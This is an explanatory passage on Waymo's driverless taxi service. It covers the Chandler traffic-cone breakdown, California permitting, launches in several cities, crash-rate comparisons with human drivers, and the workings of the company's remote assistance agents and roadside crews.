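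Waymo blamed the remote specialist. In a statement to Johnson, quoted by Vice, the company said that fleet response had "provided incorrect guidance", which made it hard for the ADS to resume its route. It told CNN Business that the guidance was "improper" but would not say what the guidance was. According to the BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*, the company also said that the car had operated safely throughout and that Waymo had since improved its "operational process".

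The explanation is believable, but it doesn't account for why the ADS needed help with a coned-off lane. Waymo (2020) had written in its safety report eight months earlier that its software could understand when cones were blocking a lane. Nor does it account for why neither the ADS nor the staff corrected the problem for a long time after the bad advice. If the guidance did change the car's trajectory, as CNN Business reported, it was closer to a plan than to a fact about the road. Nobody drove the car remotely, so the incident does not contradict Waymo's claim that its remote staff only advise, but their bad advice on a non-urgent question still left a minivan stopped in traffic.

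Templeton (2021), in *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation*, disputed that the minivan had been safe. Other motorists had to drive into the oncoming lane or the roadworks to pass it, and the rescue driver had to walk through traffic to reach it. He thought the original mistake was forgivable but the recovery was much worse. Each time the minivan moved, the system cancelled the rescue, then had to restart it when the minivan got stuck. The minivan could also still drive off until the rescue driver was about to open the door, when a signal froze it.

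Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN Business he was surprised that nobody had ordered the car to stay put. According to Waymo's readiness paper, remote assistants could make a car pull over and stop. The employee talking to Johnson over the car's speakers may not have been able to do this, since Waymo had told California in 2018 that its rider support and fleet response teams were separate. That would also explain why the employee did not know whether the car was moving.

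### The driver in the van

The roadside crew finally ended the trip. Templeton describes crews of two waiting in vans around the service area. *A driverless Waymo got stuck in traffic and then tried to run* reports that the employee on the speakers told Johnson the crews were usually "two to five miles out" and that Waymo had never assigned one to each car. According to a Waymo help page for riders, these workers unlock a stranded car, get into the driver's seat and drive the passenger the rest of the way. Waymo calls them "autonomous specialists" there, a name it also uses for its safety drivers. Waymo had taken the human driver out of each car but kept some drivers nearby, minutes away and shared among many cars.

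This arrangement follows partly from the ban on remote driving, because someone has to go to the car when remote advice fails and it cannot find its own way out. Templeton accepted that network delay makes remote driving risky, particularly at speed, but argued for an exception in cases like this one, where a remote driver could have moved the minivan a few yards out of traffic. He also suggested asking the passenger, who could see which lane was closed, and letting a licensed passenger drive as a last resort. Waymo's help page, however, tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or pedals.

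It is hard to say how common such failures were. Johnson had taken 146 Waymo trips and complained that people were ignoring his 53 other videos, in which the car "works just fine". Templeton guessed that Waymo had driven about eight million miles in the Chandler area by then, and thought even 16 failures like this one would be a respectable rate. But for most of those miles, a safety driver was aboard and could have steered around the cones.

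## 2022 to 2025: the same sequence repeated in other cities

At the start of 2022, members of the public could ride in a Waymo without a safety driver only in the suburbs of Phoenix. Over the next four years, the company removed safety drivers in one city after another, following much the same steps each time. Staff drive the cars by hand to map the streets, then sit behind the wheel while the ADS drives. Once Waymo is satisfied, the cars run without a safety driver, first for employees, then for invited members of the public, and finally for anyone with the app.

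According to Axios' *Waymo debuts in Minneapolis* (2025), Waymo spokesperson Chris Bonelli said when the company arrived in the city in November 2025 that testing would begin downtown and that the safety drivers would leave once Waymo had validated its technology on local streets. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that the company compares its cars' driving in a new city with a "proven baseline" and adjusts the software for any local peculiarities it finds. It does not define the baseline, so going driverless still depends on Waymo's private judgement, as it did in Chandler in 2020.

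The important change for safety comes when employees start riding without a safety driver. They are only passengers, so the ADS already has to drive on its own, and remote staff already have to deal with cars that get stuck. Opening the service to the public adds cars, trips and witnesses.

### San Francisco, one permit at a time

Waymo and its predecessor at Google had been driving in San Francisco for about twelve years before Waymo offered rides there. Employees could hail a car from February 2021, according to Quartz's *Waymo self-driving cars will go fully driverless in San Francisco*. On 24 August 2021, Waymo announced in *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco* that it was opening the service to selected residents, whom it called Trusted Testers. The cars still had safety drivers aboard.

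Waymo needed permission from two California agencies to go further. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers, so it decides whether the cars may carry the public and whether the company may charge fares.

| Date | Agency | What Waymo could now do |
|---|---|---|
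| 2014 | DMV | Test with a safety driver |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test without one |
| September 2021 | DMV | Use its cars for a commercial service |
| February 2022 | CPUC | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| November 2022 | DMV | Use driverless cars for a commercial service |
| November 2022 | CPUC | Carry the public in driverless cars, free of charge |
| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge for driverless rides |

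The DMV placed fewer restrictions on Waymo than on its main competitor, Cruise, which belonged to General Motors. Waymo's commercial permit covered roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog (California DMV, 2021). Cruise could run only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 mph.

In late March 2022, a Jaguar with nobody at the wheel picked up a Waymo engineer for coffee and the trip to work, according to Waymo's *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay* (2022). Waymo needed no new permit for driverless passengers because, as the CPUC explains, the relevant CPUC permits apply only to carrying members of the public. Waymo received the permissions it needed for public riders in November 2022. *Waymo Robotaxis Open to Public in Phoenix, Granted San Francisco License* (Hope, 2022) reported the DMV's change, and SFist's *Waymo can now offer driverless rides but can't charge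 for them* (2022) covered the CPUC's a few days later. Waymo began inviting the general public into driverless cars in San Francisco that December (Waymo, 2022).

Waymo spent some of the nine months between the first employee ride and the first public ride obtaining permits, so that gap is a poor measure of how long the software took to improve.

### The vote of August 2023

Waymo applied for the last permit on 12 December 2022. By the time the CPUC voted on 10 August 2023, Waymo and Cruise could already carry passengers across San Francisco at any hour without a safety driver. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) points out that the vote was about whether they could charge for these rides. But fares would give the companies a reason to run many more cars, and the city wanted conditions attached first.

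CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) reports that three city bodies, including the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, had documented automated cars blocking traffic. They acknowledged that most of these cars were not Waymo's, but said they could not tell whether Waymo's drove better or just drove less. They asked the CPUC to keep driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and make the companies disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The California Transit Association complained that driverless cars had held up trams and buses. On the other side, 38 organisations and politicians wrote in support, including the American Council of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

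The CPUC refused to impose any limits. It reasoned that the DMV, which judges whether the cars are technically safe, had already approved Waymo for the whole city at all hours, and that the CPUC's own rules set no performance targets that Waymo could have missed. It shared the city's concern about cars stopping in unsafe places and staying there until they could be "remotely moved or manually retrieved". Waymo had told California in 2018 that it could not drive its cars remotely, so for Waymo "remotely moved" could only mean that a person gave advice and the ADS acted on it. If that failed, someone had to retrieve the car in person, as in Chandler.

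The city also argued that Waymo's cars had more injury crashes per mile than human drivers did. The CPUC rightly rejected this analysis, which covered six months and an estimated 1.9 million miles. It appeared to rest on two crashes, far too few to establish a rate, and both Waymos had a safety driver aboard. In one crash, a car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow. In the other, a driver claimed that a merging Waymo had caused two other vehicles to collide, but Waymo said nothing touched its own car.

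The CPUC's answer on unexpected stops was weaker. It called the city's reports anecdotes and said it needed systematic data, but conceded that its own reporting rules might not provide enough information. The city had asked for such systematic reporting. According to comments published by SFMTA, the city's transport agencies had also warned that complaints were rising and that the draft approval contained no conditions to deal with them. Unlike crash reports, a count of unexpected stops would have shown how often the ADS and its remote helpers together failed to keep a car moving.

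Three commissioners voted for the permit and one, Genevieve Shiroma, voted against it. Mission Local (2023) reported that she wanted to wait until November so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars away from emergency scenes. Days earlier, senior police and fire officials had again said the cars were "not ready for prime time". Mission Local also noted that John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been Cruise's lawyer until 2021 and did not recuse himself.

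Waymo (2023) said it would start charging within weeks and gradually admit new riders from a waiting list of more than 100,000. At the time, it was giving over 10,000 public rides a week in San Francisco and Phoenix, all without a safety driver. Axios' *Waymo opens driverless car services to anyone in San Francisco* (2024) reports that the waiting list ended on 25 June 2024. Waymo (2024) said nearly 300,000 people had signed up by then.

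### Five more launches

Waymo started in central Phoenix while it was waiting for permits in California. It had been testing quietly in Phoenix before it announced the expansion in March 2022, according to DTPHX, a site about the city's downtown. On 30 August it began carrying invited riders without a safety driver, though trips to the airport still had one, according to the Queen Creek Sun Times article *Waymo announces rider only mode in downtown Phoenix*. Anyone with the app could ride downtown from November.

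The table compares San Francisco with the five launches that followed. The last column shows the time from the first date in each row to the first driverless trips.

| City | Preparation with people at the wheel | First driverless trips | Public driverless rides | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | February 2021 | March 2022 | December 2022, by invitation; June 2024, everyone | 13 |
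| Central Phoenix | March 2022 | August 2022 | August 2022, by invitation; November 2022, everyone | 5 |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | February 2023 | March 2024, by invitation; November 2024, everyone | 4 |
| Austin | March 2023 | March 2024 | Late 2024, early riders; 2025, through Uber | 12 |
| Atlanta | By late 2024 | 2025 | 2025, through Uber | Unclear |
| Miami | December 2024 (plan announced) | November 2025 | 2026 | 11 |

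These starting points are not strictly comparable. The San Francisco row begins with employee rides, years after testing began, while the Los Angeles row begins with people driving manually to map neighbourhoods such as Koreatown and Santa Monica, according to 9to5Google's *Waymo starts autonomous testing in LA with no human driver*. Waymo (2023) announced tests in Austin in March 2023, declared the early tests finished in August and planned the next phase for the autumn. Driverless trips for employees began there on 6 March 2024 across 43 square miles, according to Community Impact (2024). The Miami figure is measured from the announcement of a launch plan and could be off by months in either direction.

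The time from preparation to the first driverless trip fell sharply after San Francisco, then rose again in Austin. Central Phoenix was close to suburbs that Waymo already served, which may partly explain why the process was fast there.

The wait between the first driverless trips and the first public riders had shortened by the end of the period. In Los Angeles it was 13 months, partly because of permits. In August 2023, six months after driverless testing began there, the CPUC still required a safety driver in any Waymo carrying the public in the city. Waymo moved much faster in Florida and Texas. It removed the safety drivers in Miami on 18 November 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo’s Rollout In 5 New Cities Begins Today*, 2025) and planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. About three months later, on 24 February 2026, it announced that those four cities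 were ready for riders. Miami and Orlando opened to everyone in April.

By then Waymo called going driverless "routine" and said it had fewer local quirks to adjust for with every city. The number of launches it could run at once is better evidence of this than the time each one took. In 2022 it was preparing one or two cities at a time. In November 2025 it was removing safety drivers in five cities within weeks, and by the summer of 2026 it was preparing to do so in another four (Waymo, 2026). Each launch also added to the driving its remote staff had to cover. By December 2024 Waymo was giving 150,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2024), about fifteen times as many as when the CPUC voted.

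### Freeways came last

Google's volunteers used their system only on freeways in 2012, whereas Waymo's driverless service added freeways last. When Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone, it did not use freeways, which could make trips across the city longer and more expensive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis open for business in Los Angeles* (2024). Bonelli told the newspaper that Waymo would keep testing so that it could offer freeway routes later.

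In 2021, the DMV had approved Waymo for San Francisco roads of up to 65 mph, so permits did not cause the delay in freeway trips there. In January 2024, Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024) announced driverless freeway trips around Phoenix for employees only. By then, Waymo's cars and lorries had driven millions of freeway miles with a specialist aboard. Employees in Los Angeles got the same access a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway trips to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

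Dmitri Dolgov, by then Waymo's co-chief executive, called driverless freeway travel "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", in a statement quoted by KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Freeways have no junctions to cross and few pedestrians, but rare events at high speed make them difficult to drive. A car at 65 mph has about twice the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph, the highest speed limit on the roads in Waymo's 2020 Phoenix study, so a crash is likely to do more harm. Because dangerous events are rare, a company also has to drive a long way to encounter enough of them.

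Remote assistance is also less useful at that speed. On a city street, a car that needs help can often stop and wait for an answer, with little consequence beyond annoying other drivers. On a freeway, it travels almost 150 metres in five seconds, and stopping in the lane could cause a serious crash. The ADS therefore has to resolve more problems by itself, or at least get the car off the road. Waymo did not give this limitation as the reason for the delay, but it follows from how remote assistance works. Waymo suspended its freeway service for part of mid-2026, and again in November 2026 after an order from California's DMV.

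### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo had 65,000 driverless miles to report in 2020 and over 127 million by September 2025. Over those 127 million miles, it reported 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. According to CleanTechnica, the update containing these figures was the first to include detailed results for Austin. Waymo later reported a 92 per cent reduction over 170 million miles.

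The newest update covers 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Waymo gives the reductions and the number of crashes avoided on its safety website, and the totals below are calculated from those figures.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
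| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |

The first row is based on only three crashes, so chance could have affected it. If the human figure is right, a standard 95 per cent interval for a count of three puts the true reduction between 85 and 99 per cent. The other two rows are based on many more crashes.

The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both cars, so counting the collision once would make human drivers look safer than they are. The researchers also raise the human rate for all injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 per cent not reported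 to police. They make no such correction for the other two outcomes, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to Waymo.

The choice of human benchmark strongly affects the headline percentages. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is fairly similar across cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco have injury crashes far more often. An error in one city's benchmark could change its result considerably, though only an enormous error would erase a 65 per cent reduction.

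The benchmark is also easier to beat than the competent, careful driver of Waymo's 2020 standard, because it includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo says nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, and that no public data exist for taxi drivers either. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. It also combines results from all its software versions and has too few freeway miles to draw conclusions about freeways.

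Some of the cars are empty between trips, which lowers the injury count a little. This cannot explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag deployments show the same 82 per cent reduction.

There is less independent evidence than the volume of data suggests. Waymo's researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. The crash counts come from reports that the company must file with the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims instead, but it did this work with Waymo. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions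 were 86 and 90 per cent. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates consider Waymo's published data incomplete. The evidence that the cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets is nonetheless strong, because police records, airbag deployments and insurance claims all support this conclusion.

### Crash rates include the remote help

Every mile in these comparisons was driverless, but remote assistance was available throughout, so the results measure the ADS and its remote staff as one system. Waymo's safety website addresses whether its cars are really autonomous if people sometimes assist them. The company says remote assistance has been part of the design from the beginning and is one reason it could expand safely. If that is right, remote assistance contributed to the low crash rate.

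Remote assistance probably deserves little credit for the crashes avoided at intersections, where Waymo's record differs most from the benchmark. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark. When another driver runs a red light, the ADS has to brake or swerve by itself because there is no time to send pictures to remote staff and wait for an answer. Remote staff could prevent crashes earlier and less visibly, for example by telling a car to avoid a blocked road. They could also cause crashes by giving bad advice or leaving a car stationary in traffic for too long.

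Waymo's smallest significant reduction is in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against an expected 169, and they make up almost half of all its injury crashes. The 88 include any in which someone hit a Waymo that had stopped unexpectedly, but Waymo does not say how many of those there were or whether any of the cars were waiting for remote help. A stopped car that only blocks the road is not counted in the comparison. This excludes the minivan among the cones in Chandler and any car that waited for answers during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout without being hit. To separate the work of the ADS from that of the remote staff, researchers would need to match the crash reports with a log of assistance requests, which Waymo's downloadable data do not include.

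## How a Waymo car asks for help and what the remote worker can do

Waymo's crash statistics cover each car and its remote staff as one system and do not show how the two communicate. The fullest public descriptions of that communication are *Fleet response*, a Waymo blog post of May 2024, and Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of 17 February 2026, signed by Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations. Both explain the procedure clearly but give few numbers. They also describe how Waymo intends the system to work, and it has not always worked that way on the street.

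### One request from start to finish

Waymo calls its remote workers agents. In an example from the 2024 post, a car approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The ADS cannot determine with confidence whether they mark a closed lane or one that shifts to one side, so it sends an assistance request.

According to the letter, agents help only when a car contacts them and do not continuously monitor a car or a group of cars. In 2018, Waymo told California that its fleet response specialists monitored the status of its cars in real time, so the job seems to have narrowed since then.

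Waymo told Markey that a car may also ask for more context as an extra safeguard, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". These requests go beyond SAE International's definition of remote assistance, which is help with situations that an ADS cannot manage. They also make the number of requests a poor measure of how often cars get stuck. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Koopman argues that frequent requests may make a fleet harder to scale economically but are not a safety problem. He worries about a car that doesn't ask for help when it should because it "is driving confused without realizing it".

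The request goes to what Waymo calls the work assignment pool, where software matches it with an available agent who holds a certificate for that type of request. Agents' accounts give them access only to the tools they have qualified to use, and agents cannot alter the records that control this access. For example, an agent who has qualified only to check whether a car is empty cannot draw a path for it.

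The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D model of what the ADS perceives, and can compare the two. If the video shows a row of cones continuing behind a parked van and the model does not, the missing cones are probably why the car asked for help. The agent can also rewind the video, for example to see whether the driver of a stopped lorry has just walked away from it.

The agent usually answers a specific question. Here, the agent confirms which lane the cones close. The ADS combines this with its sensor data, plans its own path through the roadworks and steers the car. It can also reject the answer or delay acting on it. Waymo says it tests this ability with every new software release, but it does not report how often its cars reject advice.

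The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city. Waymo says an exchange typically lasts only seconds, and its systems log each one. Because agents are not tied to particular cars, a small staff can serve a large fleet. But if a car on a difficult street requests help again a minute later, a different agent may have to work out the scene from the beginning.

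### What the car does in the meantime

The ADS keeps driving while it waits for a reply, and often it no longer needs one, for example because it gets a clearer view of the cones as it approaches or the lorry ahead moves off. Waymo told Markey that a "vast majority" of requests end this way, before an agent has answered. Three weeks earlier, Waymo had written only "a majority" in the passenger safety plan attached to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the CPUC. Neither document gives a percentage.

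The car may stop if its question remains unresolved, or even after an agent has answered if the automated driving system (ADS) determines that stopping is safest. Sometimes it can later resume driving by itself. If it cannot, a roadside crew comes to drive it away.

For some requests, the car has to wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in a separate filing that its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, then "wait until their requests are addressed". In this kind of request, a confirmation check, the ADS already has a plan and asks a person to approve it. The ADS still does all the steering and braking, but having to wait for a reply is hard to reconcile with the letter, which generally describes advice as something the ADS can accept or reject.

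Bryant Walker Smith thinks a Waymo's level of automation could depend on what the car does while it waits for help. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* repeats this argument, which he first made earlier in 2025, when he did not know what the car does while waiting. He considers the car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 arguably describes it better. SAE International's current wording leaves room for dispute because it allows some stops in the travel lane to count as minimal risk conditions. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as one.

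His argument is a good one for a car stopped at a dark signal, because most human drivers would take their turn and go. But Level 3 does not fit Waymo well either, because its agents cannot take over the driving. The car depends on a person for a decision, a case that SAE International's levels do not clearly cover.

Waymo designed its cars to look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot maintain a stable link with remote staff. A car can do this by itself, but because it ends its trip when it loses contact, it needs the connection to provide a taxi service. As Waymo describes it, the present design therefore relies on remote staff always being reachable.

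### From checking the seats to drawing a path

The letter says the agents' tasks range from simple cabin checks to suggesting paths around obstacles. Together, the letter and the 2024 post describe four main kinds of help.

| Kind of help | Example | What the agent supplies | What the ADS still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the cabin | Is the car empty and clean? | A fact about the inside of the car | All of the driving |
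| Answering a question about the scene | Which lane do the cones close? | A reading of the road | Decides how to respond, and drives |
| Choosing a lane | Use the left lane | A lane, or a lane to avoid | Decides when and how to move over |
| Proposing a path | Go round the obstacle this way | A route over the ground | Checks that the path is clear, picks the moment, steers and brakes |

The agent's share of the decision grows with each row. Lane choice covers two tools. An agent can mark a lane as closed, which influences the car's path indirectly because the ADS still chooses among the remaining lanes, or ask the car to use a particular lane. Waymo reserves proposed paths for the most complex situations. It does not publish how the requests divide among these four kinds, so outsiders cannot tell whether path proposals are routine or very rare.

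A remote agent's simple answer can allow the car to do something that the road rules usually forbid. AutoVision News describes an example from an industry guideline in which roadworks crews have sprayed temporary lane lines that lead onto the shoulder. The ADS can interpret the lines and has a plan, but it requests approval first because it does not normally drive on the shoulder. The agent looks at the pictures and approves the plan without drawing a path or choosing a lane.

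According to Waymo's safety plan for California, remote staff can also help a car make a multi-point turn or route it away from an obstruction. They can play recorded messages through its outside speakers, such as a request for the driver behind to back up. The messages are meant to get other people to make room for the car, rather than to advise the car itself.

### The cyclist and the driveway

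Waymo published two videos with its 2024 post. The first shows an agent's screen as the agent supplies context to a car dealing with an active emergency vehicle. McNamara's letter cites this video as an example of a request.

In the second video, a Waymo on a narrow, blocked street needs to make way for a truck. Waymo's cars do not normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance lets this one make more room. The ADS waits before following the suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to create space. The agent then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does.

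Waymo presents the delay as evidence that the ADS has the final say. The video does show the ADS choosing when to move and protecting the cyclist without help, but the ADS only postponed the agent's plan and did not reject it. A cyclist is also an easy test, because sensors can detect a moving person whatever the agent has proposed. The ADS would have more difficulty recognising that a physically clear path is a bad idea, such as one that leads into a street the police have just closed. One video chosen by the company cannot show how the ADS would handle that.

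The video also shows that help can take more than one message. The agent guided the car off its normal route and then back onto the road, so a person decided much of the manoeuvre's overall shape. In SAE International's roadworks example, the assistant supplies just one new path and the car completes its trip. The definition doesn't limit how many paths an agent may propose in a row, but a long enough series of short ones would begin to resemble driving. The help in the video still counts as assistance because the car makes its own checks and is free to wait.

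### Milliseconds and seconds

Markey had asked Waymo for average and worst-case delays at each site, covering how long a car waits before a person starts work on its request and how long it then takes to act on the person's instruction. Waymo answered with two figures that measure different things.

The median one-way network delay between a car and an agent is about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo describes the average time from a car's request to the arrival of the answer only as "a matter of seconds". This includes the network delay in both directions and the time the agent needs to look at the scene, decide and enter a reply.

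The agent's location therefore makes little difference to the total wait. If an agent takes four seconds to study the pictures and answer, the total with network delay is 4.3 seconds from a US centre and 4.5 seconds from one abroad. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public summary published on the same day as the letter, compares the connection to the blink of an eye. That is fair for the connection, but an answer takes far longer, and Waymo says it did not design assistance requests to help its cars avoid collisions.

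Waymo also argues that physical distance matters much less than the layout of the network, noting that its two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. This is true within the United States, because light in a fibre-optic cable covers 1,000 miles in about 8 milliseconds, a small part of the 150-millisecond total. But the 8,500 miles to the Philippines take almost 70 milliseconds, which is most of the 100-millisecond difference between the US and foreign figures. That is still a small fraction of the time an agent needs to reply. For comparison, May Mobility reported delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds to its single centre in Michigan.

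Neither of Waymo's figures shows how long the delays can get. The median doesn't show how slow the slowest messages are, and an average of "seconds" could include a few requests that took minutes. A request's time in the queue also has no natural limit. It is close to zero while agents are free, but it can become much longer than all the other delays combined when many cars ask at once, as they did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Waymo did not give Markey a worst-case figure.

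If a car detects a collision, Waymo aims to alert its staff in about 100 milliseconds so that a person can confirm what happened. The car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision.

### The people who answer

Waymo's agents work at four sites: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. About half of the agents are in the United States and half are in the Philippines. Around 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026. If a site fails, software moves its work to the others.

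The company hires its overseas agents through outside vendors but supervises them directly. The agents need a valid licence recognised by the Philippine Land Transportation Office and English at level B2 on the European scale (roughly upper intermediate). They also learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Waymo expects to keep a mix of local and international staff as it expands to other countries.

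Every applicant must have had a clean driving record for at least five years and pass a criminal background check, a drug test, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. The last two matter because agents interpret traffic signals and judge gaps on a screen. Applicants also need a driving licence, although agents never drive the cars. Aurora told Markey that requiring a licence lets it check applicants' driving histories, which may be as useful as knowing that they can drive. Every three months, Waymo tests a random 45 per cent of its agents for drugs and alcohol. If each selection is independent, an agent has about a 91 per cent chance of being tested at least once in a year.

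Training begins with lectures on what the automated driving system can do. Trainees watch experienced agents, practise on recordings of real events and then use the live tools under supervision. An instructor evaluates them at each level, and they must pass a separate test for each type of request before they handle it alone. Waymo does not say how long the course now lasts. In 2018 it lasted three weeks. Motional, another robotaxi developer, now trains its remote staff for about 60 days.

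All agents must recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work. Waymo measures agents on both correctness and speed, which can conflict. An agent who answers without rewinding the video saves several seconds but may miss why the car asked for help. The threat of losing certification should discourage haste, but Waymo has not published an error rate that would show whether it does.

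Typical shifts last nine hours, compared with 12 at Aurora, and overlap by one hour. Agents may log out whenever they are tired, and the software stops sending them requests until they reconnect. When the queue is long, each agent who takes a break leaves the others with more requests to answer.

### The Event Response Team

Some problems require more than answering the ADS's questions. After a collision, for example, someone has to speak to the passenger and the police, collect evidence for the regulator's reports and arrange a tow. Waymo gives this work to its Event Response Team, made up of its most senior agents, who are all in the United States. Waymo can therefore move this work between Arizona and Michigan but not to the Philippines.

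The team's agents are trained in remote assistance, dealing with the authorities and supporting riders, which used to be separate jobs. An agent who can both talk to the people at the scene and assist the car should be better able to handle a breakdown like the one among the cones in Chandler. A different team still answers riders' ordinary questions, and roadside crews still retrieve the cars.

Event Response agents cannot drive a car out of the way, but they can let a police officer do it. Each car has a QR code on a window that connects emergency workers to a Waymo hotline. An agent can then authorise the officer to switch the car to manual mode.

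An officer in Austin had to move a Waymo himself in March 2026, after a mass shooting. The car was picking up a passenger nearby when it stopped sideways in the road during a U-turn, blocking an ambulance. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, the officer scanned the code and got into the car about 30 seconds later. With help from Waymo's specialists, he took nearly another minute to turn off the ADS and drive into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and the police reported no serious consequences.

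The hotline worked only because an officer was free to use it during an emergency. A remote driver might have moved the car sooner, but steering it through a crowd by video would also have been risky.

### A push at two miles per hour

Waymo's closest tool to remote driving is for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, where waiting for a roadside crew would be dangerous. A specially trained Event Response agent can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

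The low speed removes most of the difficulty that signal delay causes for remote drivers. At 2 mph, a car moves only about 27 centimetres in the 0.3 seconds a signal takes to reach a US centre and return. It would take about 17 seconds to travel 15 metres, which is a long time in a freeway lane but much less than the wait for a crew.

Waymo had disclosed the tool before Markey asked about it. In the March 2025 version of its passenger safety plan, Waymo told California that Event Response agents could "remotely move" a car out of a freeway lane under strict limits. By January 2026, Waymo had changed the plan's wording to "remotely reposition", and the letter described the agent as able only to "prompt" the car. These descriptions probably refer to the same tool, though each successive wording sounds a little less like driving.

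The tool does not fit SAE International's definition of remote assistance very well, because remote assistance is meant to help a trip continue, and this tool gets a stranded car to a safer place to stop. SAE International counts reaching such a stop as part of the "fallback", and it classes a distant person who performs any of the fallback in real time as a remote driver.

Whether the agent is driving therefore depends on what the ADS does while the car is moving. If the ADS watches for traffic, controls the speed and stops for a person in the way, the agent has only approved a manoeuvre that the ADS performs. If the agent has to watch the cameras and stop the car, the agent is a remote driver, even without a steering wheel. SAE International likewise classes an owner who parks a car by holding down a button on the key fob as a remote driver. Waymo does not explain who has to watch the path.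 The fixed steering angles suggest that the ADS is not planning its own route in the usual way, because if it were, it would adjust the steering as the car moved.

Tesla's letter to Markey offers some support for the more lenient reading. Tesla openly allows remote driving as a last resort, so it had no reason to avoid the term. It still classed a similar movement, a short, low-speed "nudge" forwards or backwards, as a command that its staff can send to a car rather than as direct control.

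Using the tool would not change the car's level of automation. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 delivery vehicle on a closed campus has a fault and parks itself at the roadside, and a remote driver then drives it back to its yard. The vehicle is still Level 4 because it reached the minimal risk condition by itself. An agent could also switch from assistant to remote driver during a trip.

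The tool may contradict Waymo's description of its staff. Just before introducing it in the letter, Waymo states that it has no humans "who are able to start driving an AV remotely". If agents using the tool have to watch the path and stop the car, that statement is wrong, because a few of Waymo's staff can drive a car remotely at walking pace or slower. Waymo's narrower claim, that it has never used remote driving, would still be true of its public service as of February 2026. But the tool is at least close to the remote driving function that Waymo told California in 2018 it did not intend to have.

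The tool resembles what Templeton proposed after the Chandler breakdown, but Waymo built it only for high-speed roads, so it would not have helped the minivan there or the car in Austin. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo suspended interstate driving nationwide in November 2026, so the company has had few places to use the tool since then.

### What TÜV SÜD examined

Most of what is known about this system comes from Waymo, but one outside organisation has inspected it. Waymo (2025) announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. A parallel audit covered how Waymo manages its safety case, the formal argument that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver.

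The remote assistance audit looked at policies, training and daily work. The auditors spent several days at one site, which Waymo does not name. According to the letter, they also considered cybersecurity and checked whether the agents' activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They found that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry guideline on remote assistance.

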